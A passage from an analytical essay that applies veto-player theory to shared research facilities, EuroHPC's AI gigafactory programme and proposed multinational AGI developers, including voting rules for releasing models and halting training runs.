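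CERN's founders had used a similar rule sixty years earlier. Their convention took effect once seven states had ratified it, provided that the seven would pay at least 75 per cent of the budget and included Switzerland, where the laboratory was to be built. The funding requirement suits a pooled project better than a simple count of states, because seven small contributors might have ratified the treaty without being able to pay for an accelerator.

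### Changing what happens when talks fail

Founders can leave every veto in place and still make agreement more likely by changing the default outcome. Under the Fiscal Compact, for example, when the Commission finds that a euro country's deficit is too large, the other euro countries must support the Commission's proposal unless a qualified majority of them opposes it.

The five governments that share a supercomputer have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes. If a proposal needs 65 votes to pass, the largest payer must win over either the partner with 25 votes or the partner with 15 and at least one with 10. If the proposal passes unless 65 votes oppose it, the largest payer can carry it alone, because the others have only 60. With the same votes and threshold, the second rule makes proposals harder to block and gives more power to whoever makes them, so governments have good reason to limit it to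 subjects they define in advance.

An expiry date also changes the default, but members risk losing everything if talks fail, as with the shared research facility. ESA reduces that risk by starting talks early. Its members set the level of resources for mandatory activities for five years, but must agree on a new five-year level towards the end of the third year. If they fail, the earlier decision should still fund the fourth and fifth years.

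A deadline has little effect if nothing happens when it passes. The Fiscal Compact required governments to take steps within five years to bring its contents into EU law. The five years ended at the start of 2018 without the change. The treaty stayed in force, so a government that liked the existing arrangement lost nothing by waiting.

Members can also agree on a cost formula before they know whom it will favour. CERN bases contributions on each country's average national income over the latest three years for which figures are available, and updates the shares every three years. Suppose three members have incomes of 500, 300 and 200 and pay 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If the third country's income doubles, the formula raises its share to about 33 per cent and lowers the others' to about 42 and 25. Without a formula, the third country could veto any increase in its share if the decision required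 unanimity.

CERN's council still has to approve the new scale by a two-thirds majority, and it can adjust a country's payment in special circumstances. The formula gives members a starting point that nobody chose to suit the current dispute. It works best if it is based on something members cannot easily manipulate. If payments depended on how much each country used a facility, for example, some governments might discourage their own scientists from using it.

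A badly chosen default can cause the deadlock it was meant to prevent. If a project's budget automatically rises by 5 per cent a year whenever members fail to agree, a government that wants growth has no reason to accept a cut. By choosing the default, founders also decide which members will later need the others' consent to get what they want.

### The case for keeping some vetoes

Majority rule may keep out states whose money or skills a project needs. Suppose a small country considers joining a group that will make five decisions. It expects to gain 10 from each of four decisions, but fears that its partners will outvote it on the fifth and leave it 60 worse off. It would lose 20 overall, so it stays out. If it has a veto, it can block the fifth decision and gain 40 from the other four. Its partners should grant the veto if its membership is worth more to them than the decision they would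 lose.

In the same example, a limit on losses could protect the country while obstructing its partners less than a veto would. If the treaty limits the country's loss on any one decision to 20, the country can expect to gain 20 overall and will join without a veto. Its partners can then go ahead with the fifth decision. CERN's cap on contributions and ESA's right to leave after a large overrun work roughly like this. They protect a member against the outcome it fears most and leave most other decisions to a majority.

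However, a government may refuse to share military secrets or to take part in work its voters consider immoral, whatever its partners offer. Limits on cost do not address these objections, and a veto over a short list of subjects may be the only way to persuade it to join. If the technology is dangerous, its partners may also value a veto as a way to stop unsafe work.

Vetoes also protect minorities from a lasting majority that could repeatedly take from the same members. Four partners in a project, for example, might vote every year to put new work in their own countries and charge the fifth for part of it. This is less likely when coalitions change, because the winners of one vote may need the loser's support in the next. Joint technology projects make few major decisions and often have stable alliances, so a small member has more reason to worry than it would in a parliament.

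A veto can also make a promise credible. A country may close its own laboratory because its partners have promised to let its researchers use a shared one. If a majority could withdraw that access a year later, the country would be wise to keep its laboratory, and the group would lose the saving that justified the project. This is a reason to require unanimity for changing terms that members rely on, such as access, cost shares and the ownership of inventions, but not for choosing a director or approving next year's budget.

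### Do partners stop one another from cancelling?

Some governments like joint projects because their partners will object if anyone tries to cancel. If that pressure works, a project needs fewer formal vetoes to hold its members to their promises.

Past projects give the idea limited support. Such pressure did not save the Franco-German fighter, keep France in the earlier European fighter project or prevent the cancellation of some of the joint purchases that Kanniainen and Lehtonen listed. *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018), a report by France's audit court, the Cour des comptes, also lists a Franco-British aircraft carrier programme among the failures.

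These cases disprove the claim that partners always prevent cancellation, but they cannot show whether joint projects fail less often than national ones. Testing that would require comparing projects of similar cost at the same stage, since governments drop early studies far more readily than aircraft in production. It would also require counting reductions as well as cancellations. Britain stayed in the Eurofighter programme, for example, but cut its order by almost a third.

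Partners can probably put the most pressure on a government to stay once they have signed production contracts, because leaving would then raise everyone else's costs and may bring penalties. They have less influence before that, because an unhappy government can refuse to continue at each new phase. Requiring everyone's consent can therefore end a project as well as protect it. Pressure to continue may also prolong a project that its members would be better off without.

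### What an outvoted member can still do

Members who win a vote may still depend on the losing side to help pay for what was decided. If a member that provides 20 per cent of the money stops paying, the others have to increase their contributions by a quarter or cut the work.

CERN can suspend a member's vote only when its unpaid contributions exceed the total due for the current and previous years. ESA's threshold is one year's contributions. Two-thirds of CERN's members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations, and disputes over the convention can go to the International Court of Justice. These penalties matter much less to a country that is ready to leave than to one that wants to stay, and expelling a country does not replace its contributions.

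Members can leave a joint project, as Spain left CERN in 1969 before rejoining in 1983, but leaving lawfully takes time. A country that gives CERN notice in March 2027 can withdraw at the end of 2028, whereas OCCAR's members can leave six months after giving notice. A long notice period gives the other members time to find money or redesign the project, and it discourages impulsive threats to leave. It helps little if only the departing member can make an essential part.

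A majority can therefore impose a loss on a member only if leaving the project would be worse for that member. If leaving would be better, as it might be for the government in the earlier example that could develop its own fighter, its partners will need to compensate it, do without it or drop the change, even if the treaty lets them decide without its consent.

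## What do the theories predict for computing centres owned by several states?

Governments can share a computer more exactly than an aircraft, because they can divide its time by the hour. If they dislike the terms, they can often rent computing power from a company instead. Both facts affect what Scharpf's and Tsebelis's theories predict. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, is a test of those predictions.

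### Predictions for a shared computing centre

Suppose four states have enough money for 100,000 AI chips and must all agree on where to put them. They could train a larger model with all the chips on one site than with 25,000 on each of four sites. But three of the states would then be paying for a data centre in another country and would haggle over compensation. Four equal sites would avoid that dispute. Scharpf's theory therefore predicts that governments will spread sites by a simple rule, such as one per country, and divide computing time in proportion to payment, much as the German Länder divided money by population.

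Shared financing should also produce more centres than the members need, because a host pays only part of the cost of its site but gets most of the jobs and prestige.

The theories predict that members will be slow to change their shares of computing time once they have fixed them. Suppose two states each pay for half of a computer. One has a queue of researchers, while the other uses only 60 per cent of its half, so a fifth of the machine stands idle. The second state has no reason to give up its spare hours for nothing, and it may want them later. A rule that lets states sell hours to one another would reduce the waste.

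Tsebelis's theory predicts late upgrades. The three states with a research facility of size 8 had ideal sizes of 4, 6 and 10. If those ideals double every nine months, the middle state wants more than 8 after about four months and the cautious state after nine, so requiring unanimity rather than a majority delays an expansion by about five months. If the ideals double only every three years, the delay is 21 months. Faster growth therefore shortens the delay, although each month of it may do more harm. A government can also agree that an upgrade is necessary but refuse to pay for it.

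These predictions assume that a government loses a lot by staying outside the project. If it can build or rent its own capacity cheaply, the exit test instead predicts that it will leave, or remain a member and contribute little. The project would then depend on members that want a subsidised site or cannot get the capacity elsewhere.

### Who votes in EuroHPC

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) gives EuroHPC's governing board one representative of the European Commission, who votes for the Union, and one from each participating state. They must try to reach consensus before they vote. The Union always holds half of the votes and cannot split them. How the states divide the other half depends on the decision.

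In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* added rules for AI gigafactories, which are facilities large enough to develop and run very large AI models. The table combines the main rules.

| Decision | How the states' votes count | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a member, appoint the director or set access conditions for supercomputers | Equally | The Union and at least half of the states' votes |
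| Choose the host of a supercomputer | By number and population, with only EU members voting | The Union and 55 per cent of those states, with 65 per cent of their population |
| Approve the purchase, sale or scrapping of a particular supercomputer | In proportion to each state's contribution to that machine | 75 per cent of all votes |
| Choose the companies that will build gigafactories, or set the terms of the Union's access | By number and population, with only EU members voting | The Union and 55 per cent of those states, with 65 per cent of their population |
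| Decide matters concerning the public body that oversees a particular gigafactory | In proportion to each state's payment for that gigafactory | 75 per cent of all votes |

The only states that vote on a particular machine are those that contribute to it. If three states provide 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the national money, they hold 30, 15 and 5 votes out of 100, and the Union holds 50. A decision needs 75 votes, so the largest payer can block it alone, while the other two cannot block it even together. If two states pay half each, neither can block a decision alone. Absent members count towards the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting against.

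The Commission can block every decision in the table. No single state can block the choice of a host or a gigafactory. If all 27 EU members take part, any 13 of them together can block it, as can any group with more than 35 per cent of the population, such as Germany, France and Italy. In Tsebelis's terms, choosing a site involves two veto players, the Commission and the member states as one collective player.

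EuroHPC also lacks the trap's barrier to reforming the rules, because the EU treaties allow the Council to amend the regulation by qualified majority. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) records that all delegations in fact voted for the gigafactory rules, in a written procedure that opened on 15 January and closed the next day.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

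In 2024 the Council allowed EuroHPC to support AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with services for people who want to train AI models (EuroHPC JU, 2024). The first round brought seven proposals from 15 EU members and two associated states (Kurzy.cz, *Commission receives seven proposals for AI Factories*), so some proposals must have involved more than one country. By July 2026 EuroHPC was developing 19 AI factories and 13 smaller branches, according to the German business site Mittelstand Cafe (*KI-Gigafabriken*, 2026).

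The largest AI factories will have up to 25,000 advanced processors, which the European Commission (2025) considered enough only for middle-range models. The Commission proposed gigafactories for larger models. A consultation on the proposal, which closed in June 2025, drew 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states (EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*).

EuroHPC opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026. It plans up to seven gigafactories in two groups called lots. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the sums, and Insider.gr's *Η Ελλάδα στις χώρες που διεκδικούν τα AI gigafactories της ΕΕ*, a Greek report on the bidding countries, gives the number of chips.

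| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| AI chips per project | 25,000 to 75,000 | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

If EuroHPC funds all seven in full, the EU will pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors.

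EuroHPC has not yet chosen any sites. Germany, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece support bids for the three larger sites. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Portugal has been negotiating with Spain over a joint bid. On 26 November the Portuguese government guaranteed its site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reported.

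EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December, then gave the two lots separate extensions. It expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners should begin operating within 18 months of signing their contracts, so the first gigafactories may not open until 2028 or later.

### Where the vetoes remain

A majority can choose a gigafactory but cannot make an unwilling government pay for one. The Union covers up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must provide at least as much. The companies pay the rest and the running costs. According to guidance from EuroHPC JU, a state must promise money before it can host a gigafactory, and its obligation covers only the site on its territory. Governments have no role in evaluating the bids.

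A gigafactory in one country needs the agreement of the Commission, a qualified majority of member states, the host government and the companies. A parliament that has to release the host's money may be a fifth veto player. A joint bid by Portugal and Spain would need a promise of money from both countries. They would also have to agree on which of them gets the main site, because at least one site must reach full gigafactory scale and the others may be smaller.

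Chip suppliers could, in practice, hold a veto. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their hardware. The letters show that the project depends on these companies, but no evidence has emerged that any of them has tried to block it.

Many more players can block the second phase. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available now, and the rest depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. All 27 member governments must agree on that budget, and the European Parliament must consent. A government with no interest in gigafactories could therefore hold up four-fifths of the EU's contribution in a dispute over farm subsidies. However, it would be blocking the whole budget, so other governments could offer much more for its consent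 than in a dispute about computers alone.

### Have governments spread sites and computing time by simple rules?

The rules for computing time fit the prediction closely. The Union and each participating state receive time on a gigafactory in direct proportion to what they pay towards its equipment. But buyers in an ordinary purchase also get more when they pay more, so the rules are weak evidence of whether governments distrust one another.

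Two rules for sites prevent the same countries from winning repeatedly, much as a simple formula would. Mittelstand Cafe reports that the seven gigafactories must cover at least seven countries, which would leave room for only one main site in each. For ordinary supercomputers, a country that already hosts a large or medium-sized one must wait at least five years after its selection to bid for a next-generation one, even if it has the best site.

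Regional policy could explain the same pattern. The regulation lists a computing system "broadly distributed in Europe" among EuroHPC's aims, and governments may sincerely want researchers and companies everywhere to benefit. Electricity is another reason to spread sites. Seven connections as large as Portugal's would total 1,820 megavolt-amperes, which is much harder to supply in one place. Separate sites also reduce the damage from a power cut.

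The selection may help to distinguish these explanations. The board has to choose on technical quality, likely impact and financial strength. If the two best bids come from one country and the board rejects one of them because of the seven-country rule, the rule will have limited quality in order to spread the selected bids across countries. The rule will have made no difference if the seven best bids come from seven different countries.

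### Are there too many centres?

The EU now plans more AI gigafactories with less funding. In December 2025 it expected up to five, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances ambitious gigafactory programme for AI leadership*. It later raised the number to seven after a strong response to its consultation, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Planned support fell from €20 billion to €10 billion, according to *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* in the Czech business newspaper e15. If the two figures cover the same kind of money, average support per site fell from €4 billion to about €1.4 billion.

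The smaller gigafactories will also start at a modest size. The chip ranges probably show the first and second phases, since Fakti.bg reports that the second should increase capacity by 2.5 to 3 times. If so, a Lot 1 gigafactory will begin with 25,000 chips, about as many as the largest AI factory. The seven projects together would have 220,000 chips in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. If the second phase is not funded, Europe could have seven medium-sized centres with slightly more chips in total than two full-sized gigafactories.

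Whether that is wasteful depends on what people use the centres for. Thousands of small companies can share several centres without much loss, while developers of the largest models benefit from having many chips together. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in June 2025 had the computing power of 300,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, and that the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would match the June 2025 record if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, but the record would probably be far higher by the time the gigafactory opened.

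Shared financing gives governments some reason to support too many sites, because the Union can match each euro from the host. This incentive is weaker than it was in the German hospital programme, which repaid the full cost of investment. Here companies must pay for the building, the electricity and about two-thirds of the equipment, so they have good reason to reject a wasteful site. Governments have so far planned more centres with less money for each, as the theory predicts, though they may build fewer than seven.

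### Have upgrades been late, and why?

The Council of the European Union moved quickly, adopting the rules six months after it received the Commission's proposal in July 2025. Governments had a reason to hurry because they could use grants from the EU's pandemic recovery fund only if they transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. A Council note proposed bringing the regulation into force the day after publication, instead of the usual twenty days later, to give states time to adjust their recovery plans.

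EuroHPC was slower. ECO reports that officials had aimed to open the call by the end of 2025, about seven months before it opened. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that EuroHPC had received no bids by 22 October. The lack of bids proves little, because bidders had no reason to submit early, but the later extensions show that some governments and companies were not ready.

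The extension for Lot 1 is the clearest case of a delay caused by the need for national consent. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes it to member states that needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. Under EuroHPC's earlier guidance, a government with an unfinished budget could make a provisional promise but had to confirm it six weeks before bids were due. If the final call kept that rule, the extension moved the deadline for confirming promises from 22 October to 24 December, which suits countries whose parliaments vote on the budget in autumn.

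EuroHPC extended Lot 2 for a different reason, to give bidders more time. Asked about an earlier postponement, the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen called it "very regrettable" but said that projects worth billions required several countries and companies to work together.

Commercial doubts could explain much of this delay without any veto. Participants in the process quoted by Fakti.bg said few companies wanted to rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to a requirement to divide capacity equally between training models and running them, because they estimated demand at about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running. A Commission official quoted by Insider.gr replied that existing facilities were already saturated. Both claims could be right, since AI factories give many researchers and small companies free access, and demand may be lower at commercial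 prices.

Even the commercial explanation involves joint decisions. Companies must commit to finishing both phases if the board approves and funds them, but they do not know whether the EU's next budget will include the money. A company may hesitate because it expects governments to disagree later.

No gigafactory has opened, so it is too early to tell whether governments will be slow to reallocate computing time. The agreements must last at least five years, during which each government's payment determines its share of the time. Companies typically write off such equipment over five years, so the fixed term may reflect accounting as much as distrust. Governments may lend spare time to EuroHPC, which would help if one had idle capacity and another had a queue.

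### Have states with alternatives stayed away?

Any member can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice, but it must still meet commitments it made before giving notice. Staying out of the gigafactories is even easier. Eighteen EU members signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, while Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia did not. Like ESA's optional programmes, this arrangement lets the willing states proceed without the rest.

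The list of signatories does not closely match the prediction about outside options. Germany and France signed even though they have the money and companies to build data centres at home, while some smaller countries that might gain most from sharing did not. A government may have stayed out because it could rent capacity, or because it lacked the money or electricity to host a site. Signing may also have committed rich countries to little, since each state's obligation covers only a gigafactory on its own territory. A government that wants a national data centre can use the joint programme to have the EU pay part of the cost.

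The evidence is clearer for companies. e15 reports that České Radiokomunikace, a Czech communications company, is already building a data centre near Prague and will operate it even if its bid for gigafactory funding fails. It can therefore refuse conditions that would cost it more than the subsidy is worth. If many bidders are in this position, EuroHPC will have little power to impose demands on them, and some of its money will go to centres that companies would have built anyway.

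### What an 18-month delay costs

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the quarterly addition roughly quadruples in eighteen months.

Suppose a centre would add 1 unit of capacity in a quarter when the whole world adds 100. If it opens on time, it provides 1 per cent of the new capacity. If it opens 18 months late at the same size, the world is adding 400 units and the centre provides only 0.25 per cent, a quarter of the share it would have had. For a delay of *d* months, the centre's original share is multiplied by:

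2^(−*d*/9)

The gigafactory call opened seven months late. If a fixed-size centre opened late by the same amount, its share would fall to about 58 per cent of the original. A further delay of nine weeks, the length of the Lot 1 extension from 3 December to 4 February, would reduce the remaining share by about 15 per cent, so the two delays together would roughly halve the original share. Only the nine-week extension clearly resulted from governments' need to approve money, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to their vetoes.

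The calculation assumes that the centre's computing power stays the same, but a late buyer may get better chips for the same money. If the same budget bought twice as much computing power after 18 months, the centre's share would fall to half its original level instead of a quarter, though the centre would still have lost 18 months of use.

Growth may also slow. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. If new capacity only doubled each year, a centre that opened 18 months late would keep about 35 per cent of its original share.

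## What do the theories predict for an AI developer run by several states?

A joint computing centre can serve governments that disagree about AI, because each can use its share of the computing time as it likes. But governments that jointly develop an advanced model have to agree on what to train, who may use the result and when to stop. No group of states yet runs a developer that competes with the leading companies. Researchers and think tanks have published several designs for one, and seven European governments launched a smaller joint laboratory in December 2026.

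### Who would vote on what

The best-known designs take CERN as their model. One of them, *Building CERN for AI* by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a joint undertaking, the same EU legal form as EuroHPC. Its members would be EU and neighbouring states and trusted partners such as Canada. An earlier version, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years.

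*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and computing power but cannot by themselves keep up with the United States and China. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) and *Taking control* (2023) propose a single worldwide project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. A global cap on computing power would prevent others from competing with it.

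The research organisation Forethought sets out the most detailed voting rules in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it published as unfinished work. The paper proposes a US-led "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that built a global satellite communications system in the 1960s.

| Plan | Who decides | What governments would still have to settle |
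|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Member countries keep ultimate control, and two expert boards guide the work. | The votes, which a joint undertaking's founding regulation sets |
| Bridge-power developer | Member states oversee appointed managers, who have freedom to run the project. | The voting rule, and whether to license the models or release them openly |
| MAGIC | Development goes ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe. | Which leaders and experts decide, and by what majority |
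| Intelsat for AGI | States vote in proportion to their investment. | Whether one founding member can shut down a data centre alone |

The original Intelsat gave its largest member control without letting it ignore the others. Members voted in proportion to their use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European votes. On budgets, contracts and launches, the United States needed only another 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days but could not stop them if the other four countries agreed. In practice,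 members took most decisions unanimously.

Forethought's plan for AGI has nine founding members. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project's equity, and the other eight would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that stop training the most advanced models themselves. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies that bought shares would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founding members.

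The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the second condition. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares did not count as votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make even major decisions alone. With the second condition, it would still need the support of five of its eight allies for those decisions.

The seven-country laboratory has simpler arrangements so far. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and the governments plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year, or about 11,400 AI chips running continuously.

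According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of the states will hold shares in a non-profit company that will choose the research projects and divide computing time among them. Governments will therefore probably be unable to veto individual projects. They have not yet agreed how many hours of computing time each will supply or who may reuse the models. Leaving out disputed subjects made the launch easier, as it did with the Fiscal Compact, but veto-player theory predicts that governments will argue about them again when the laboratory has something valuable to share.

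### The Baruch Plan

Governments first argued about vetoes over a dangerous new technology in 1946. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission on 14 June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest, and the United States would give up its bombs once these controls worked.

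The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto sanctions, so any of them could have broken the treaty and then blocked its own punishment. Baruch wanted to prevent this. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission.

The Soviet Union rejected this. It expected other members to side with the United States, and it wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before it accepted any controls itself. On 30 December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

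Scharpf's theory fits part of this history. A government had to agree to give up its veto, and if it refused, it remained free to build a bomb. However, the Soviet Union also objected to the inspections and to the order of the steps, and its bomb programme was already under way, so it might have refused under any voting rule. Dean Acheson, who had led work on an earlier American plan, thought the clause on sanctions added nothing useful. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could hardly punish it without a war, whatever the voting rule.

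MAGIC would face the same difficulty, because a global cap on computing power needs the consent of the states that would give up the most. Governments have not come close to agreeing on such a cap. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a body that could set AI standards, verify compliance and convene governments when systems cross capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), their statement did not define those thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

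### Funding the developer and starting a training run

If five governments set up a developer of advanced AI and require unanimity for its main decisions, each government is a veto player on funding, as is any parliament that has to release the money. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that governments would have to fund such a project because middle powers' capital markets are too shallow, and that no single government could afford it. If so, a large contributor would have a de facto veto even under majority rule, as Germany and Britain had at CERN.

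When governments fail to agree on a new budget, the old one often continues. Most joint projects can manage on it for a year or two, but an AI developer would quickly fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware and electricity for a leading training run (the computation that produces a model) will cost 2.4 times as much each year, rising from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They warn that these figures are rough. On that trend, a budget that covered a whole run in 2026 would cover about two-fifths of one in 2027 and a sixth in 2028. Governments that want to keep up would need a new agreement every year, while a government that wants a smaller project could get it by waiting.

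Starting a training run may also require the consent of the country that hosts the data centre and the company that does the work. If any of them refuses, the developer keeps its existing model while other developers improve theirs.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how fast this happens for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They timed skilled people on largely software tasks and estimated the length of task that a model can complete half the time. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. In nine months it doubles 2.5 times, which multiplies it by:

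2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, they will reach about 153 hours in nine months. A joint developer that matched them now, but then waited nine months for permission to train again, would still be at 27 hours. ITER's members took 18 months to choose a site. At the same rate of progress, task length would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

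These factors describe the length of software tasks, which is not the same as a model's value to a hospital or a ministry. A delayed run could also use better chips and methods, so the developer might recover some of the lost ground. But it might also fall further behind because it had weaker AI to help its own researchers. METR found in a separate investigation that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that most of the acceleration came from AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

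Founders could reduce the delay by approving several runs in advance and letting managers start each one if it stays within agreed limits on cost and risk. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could approve a run alone, because starting one is not listed as a major decision. Its allies would have some influence beforehand, since choosing the company would be a major decision and the safety policy would need two-thirds of the votes.

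### Protecting the model and controlling its weights

Members would also have to agree on how to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without paying to train it. If members cannot agree on stricter security, the existing measures stay in place while attackers improve. Any of the five governments might block tighter vetting because the vetting would exclude some of its own researchers.

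Sharing copies of the model makes theft more likely. If each of five members keeps a copy, and each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 23 per cent. One lax member can undo the security work of the other four, and a majority vote cannot fix this unless the members can also inspect the site and remove the copy.

*Taking control* recommends closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would let many states join the moratorium on development elsewhere but admit few people to the most advanced research. This would make leaks less likely, but states outside the inner group would have to trust those inside it. A partner that is shut out may start its own program, as Britain did after the Second World War. In August 1946 the United States passed a law that cut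 Britain off from nuclear research to which British scientists had contributed during the war. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb.

Whoever holds a model's weights can use them without permission, even if a treaty gives every member a vote on who can use the model. Forethought therefore suggests encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and dividing them among the nine founding members so that six must cooperate to unlock them. If fewer than six agree, the model stays locked, so any four could prevent its use. The United States could not run it alone, despite having most of the votes. The members would also have to prevent anyone from copying the weights after unlocking them.

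### Who can block a release?

A developer can offer a model through its own servers and later restrict or withdraw access, or it can publish the weights, which nobody can reliably recall. Forethought treats both kinds of release as major decisions. In the five-state project, any government could block either one, and the model would stay inside the project.

Abecassis and colleagues expect a multinational developer to share its technology more widely than a single country would, because members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold it from everyone. Veto-player theory suggests that this depends on the default rule for sharing. If each member automatically receives the model and may share it, one willing member is enough to spread it. But if each release needs everyone's consent, any member can block it, and adding members with different interests makes release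 less likely.

A single rule for every kind of release would work poorly. Members might let managers open the model to hospitals or companies in member states, since that access could be withdrawn, but require broad consent before publishing the weights. They would still have to agree on what happens if rivals have already released something similar, because a veto would then offer less protection than it did when the members wrote the rule.

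### How many states should it take to halt a run?

Whether unanimity makes a training run hard or easy to halt depends on what happens when members disagree. One government can keep the run going if it continues until all members agree to stop it, but can end it if the run pauses at each checkpoint until all agree to continue.

Suppose the five states each have their own experts, who judge independently whether a run has become dangerous. Each state recognises 70 per cent of dangerous runs and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe ones. If any one state can halt the run, a dangerous run continues only when all five miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. The table compares this rule with three others.

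| States needed to halt | Real dangers halted | Safe runs halted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 41% |
| Any two | 97% | 8.1% |
| Three, a majority | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% |

The best rule depends on how common real dangers are and how much harm they would do. If one review in 20 involves a real danger, a majority is the best of these four rules as long as missing a danger does less harm than about ten false halts (but more than about a quarter of one). If it does as much harm as between about 10 and 220 false halts, two states should be enough to halt the run. One state should be able to halt it alone only if missing a danger would do even more harm. A government that believes AI could kill millions of people will put the harm far above that of 220 false halts, while one that mainly fears losing a commercial race may put it below that of ten.

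False alarms also accumulate. Over ten reviews, a safe project has a 99.5 per cent chance of being halted at least once if any one state can halt it, 57 per cent if it takes two states, and 8 per cent if it takes three.

As a compromise, the members could let any one state halt a run for two weeks, after which the run would resume unless a majority voted to extend the halt. With monthly reviews, a safe project would lose about ten weeks a year to false alarms. That is a long delay at the rate of AI progress METR has measured, but the members would have two weeks to examine a warning before deciding whether to end the run.

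### Shared evidence and strategic votes

The figures apply only if the states judge independently, which they might not. If all five relied on the same report from the developer, they would be right or wrong together. Any voting rule would then stop 70 per cent of real dangers and 10 per cent of safe runs. Giving each state a veto would add no protection, because no state would have evidence that the others lacked.

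Suppose experts from each of the five states run independent tests and share the results honestly, and the states agree in advance that three warnings justify a halt. The states will then vote together, so even a unanimity rule will stop 84 per cent of real dangers. This requires the states to have compatible aims and a way to share test results without leaking secrets.

States may also consider how the others will vote. If all five must agree to halt, a state's vote matters only when the other four vote to halt. Suppose again that one review in 20 involves a real danger. After four independent warnings, even a state whose own experts found nothing should put the chance of danger at about 98 per cent. It should therefore vote to halt, so unanimity might stop more real dangers than the table shows.

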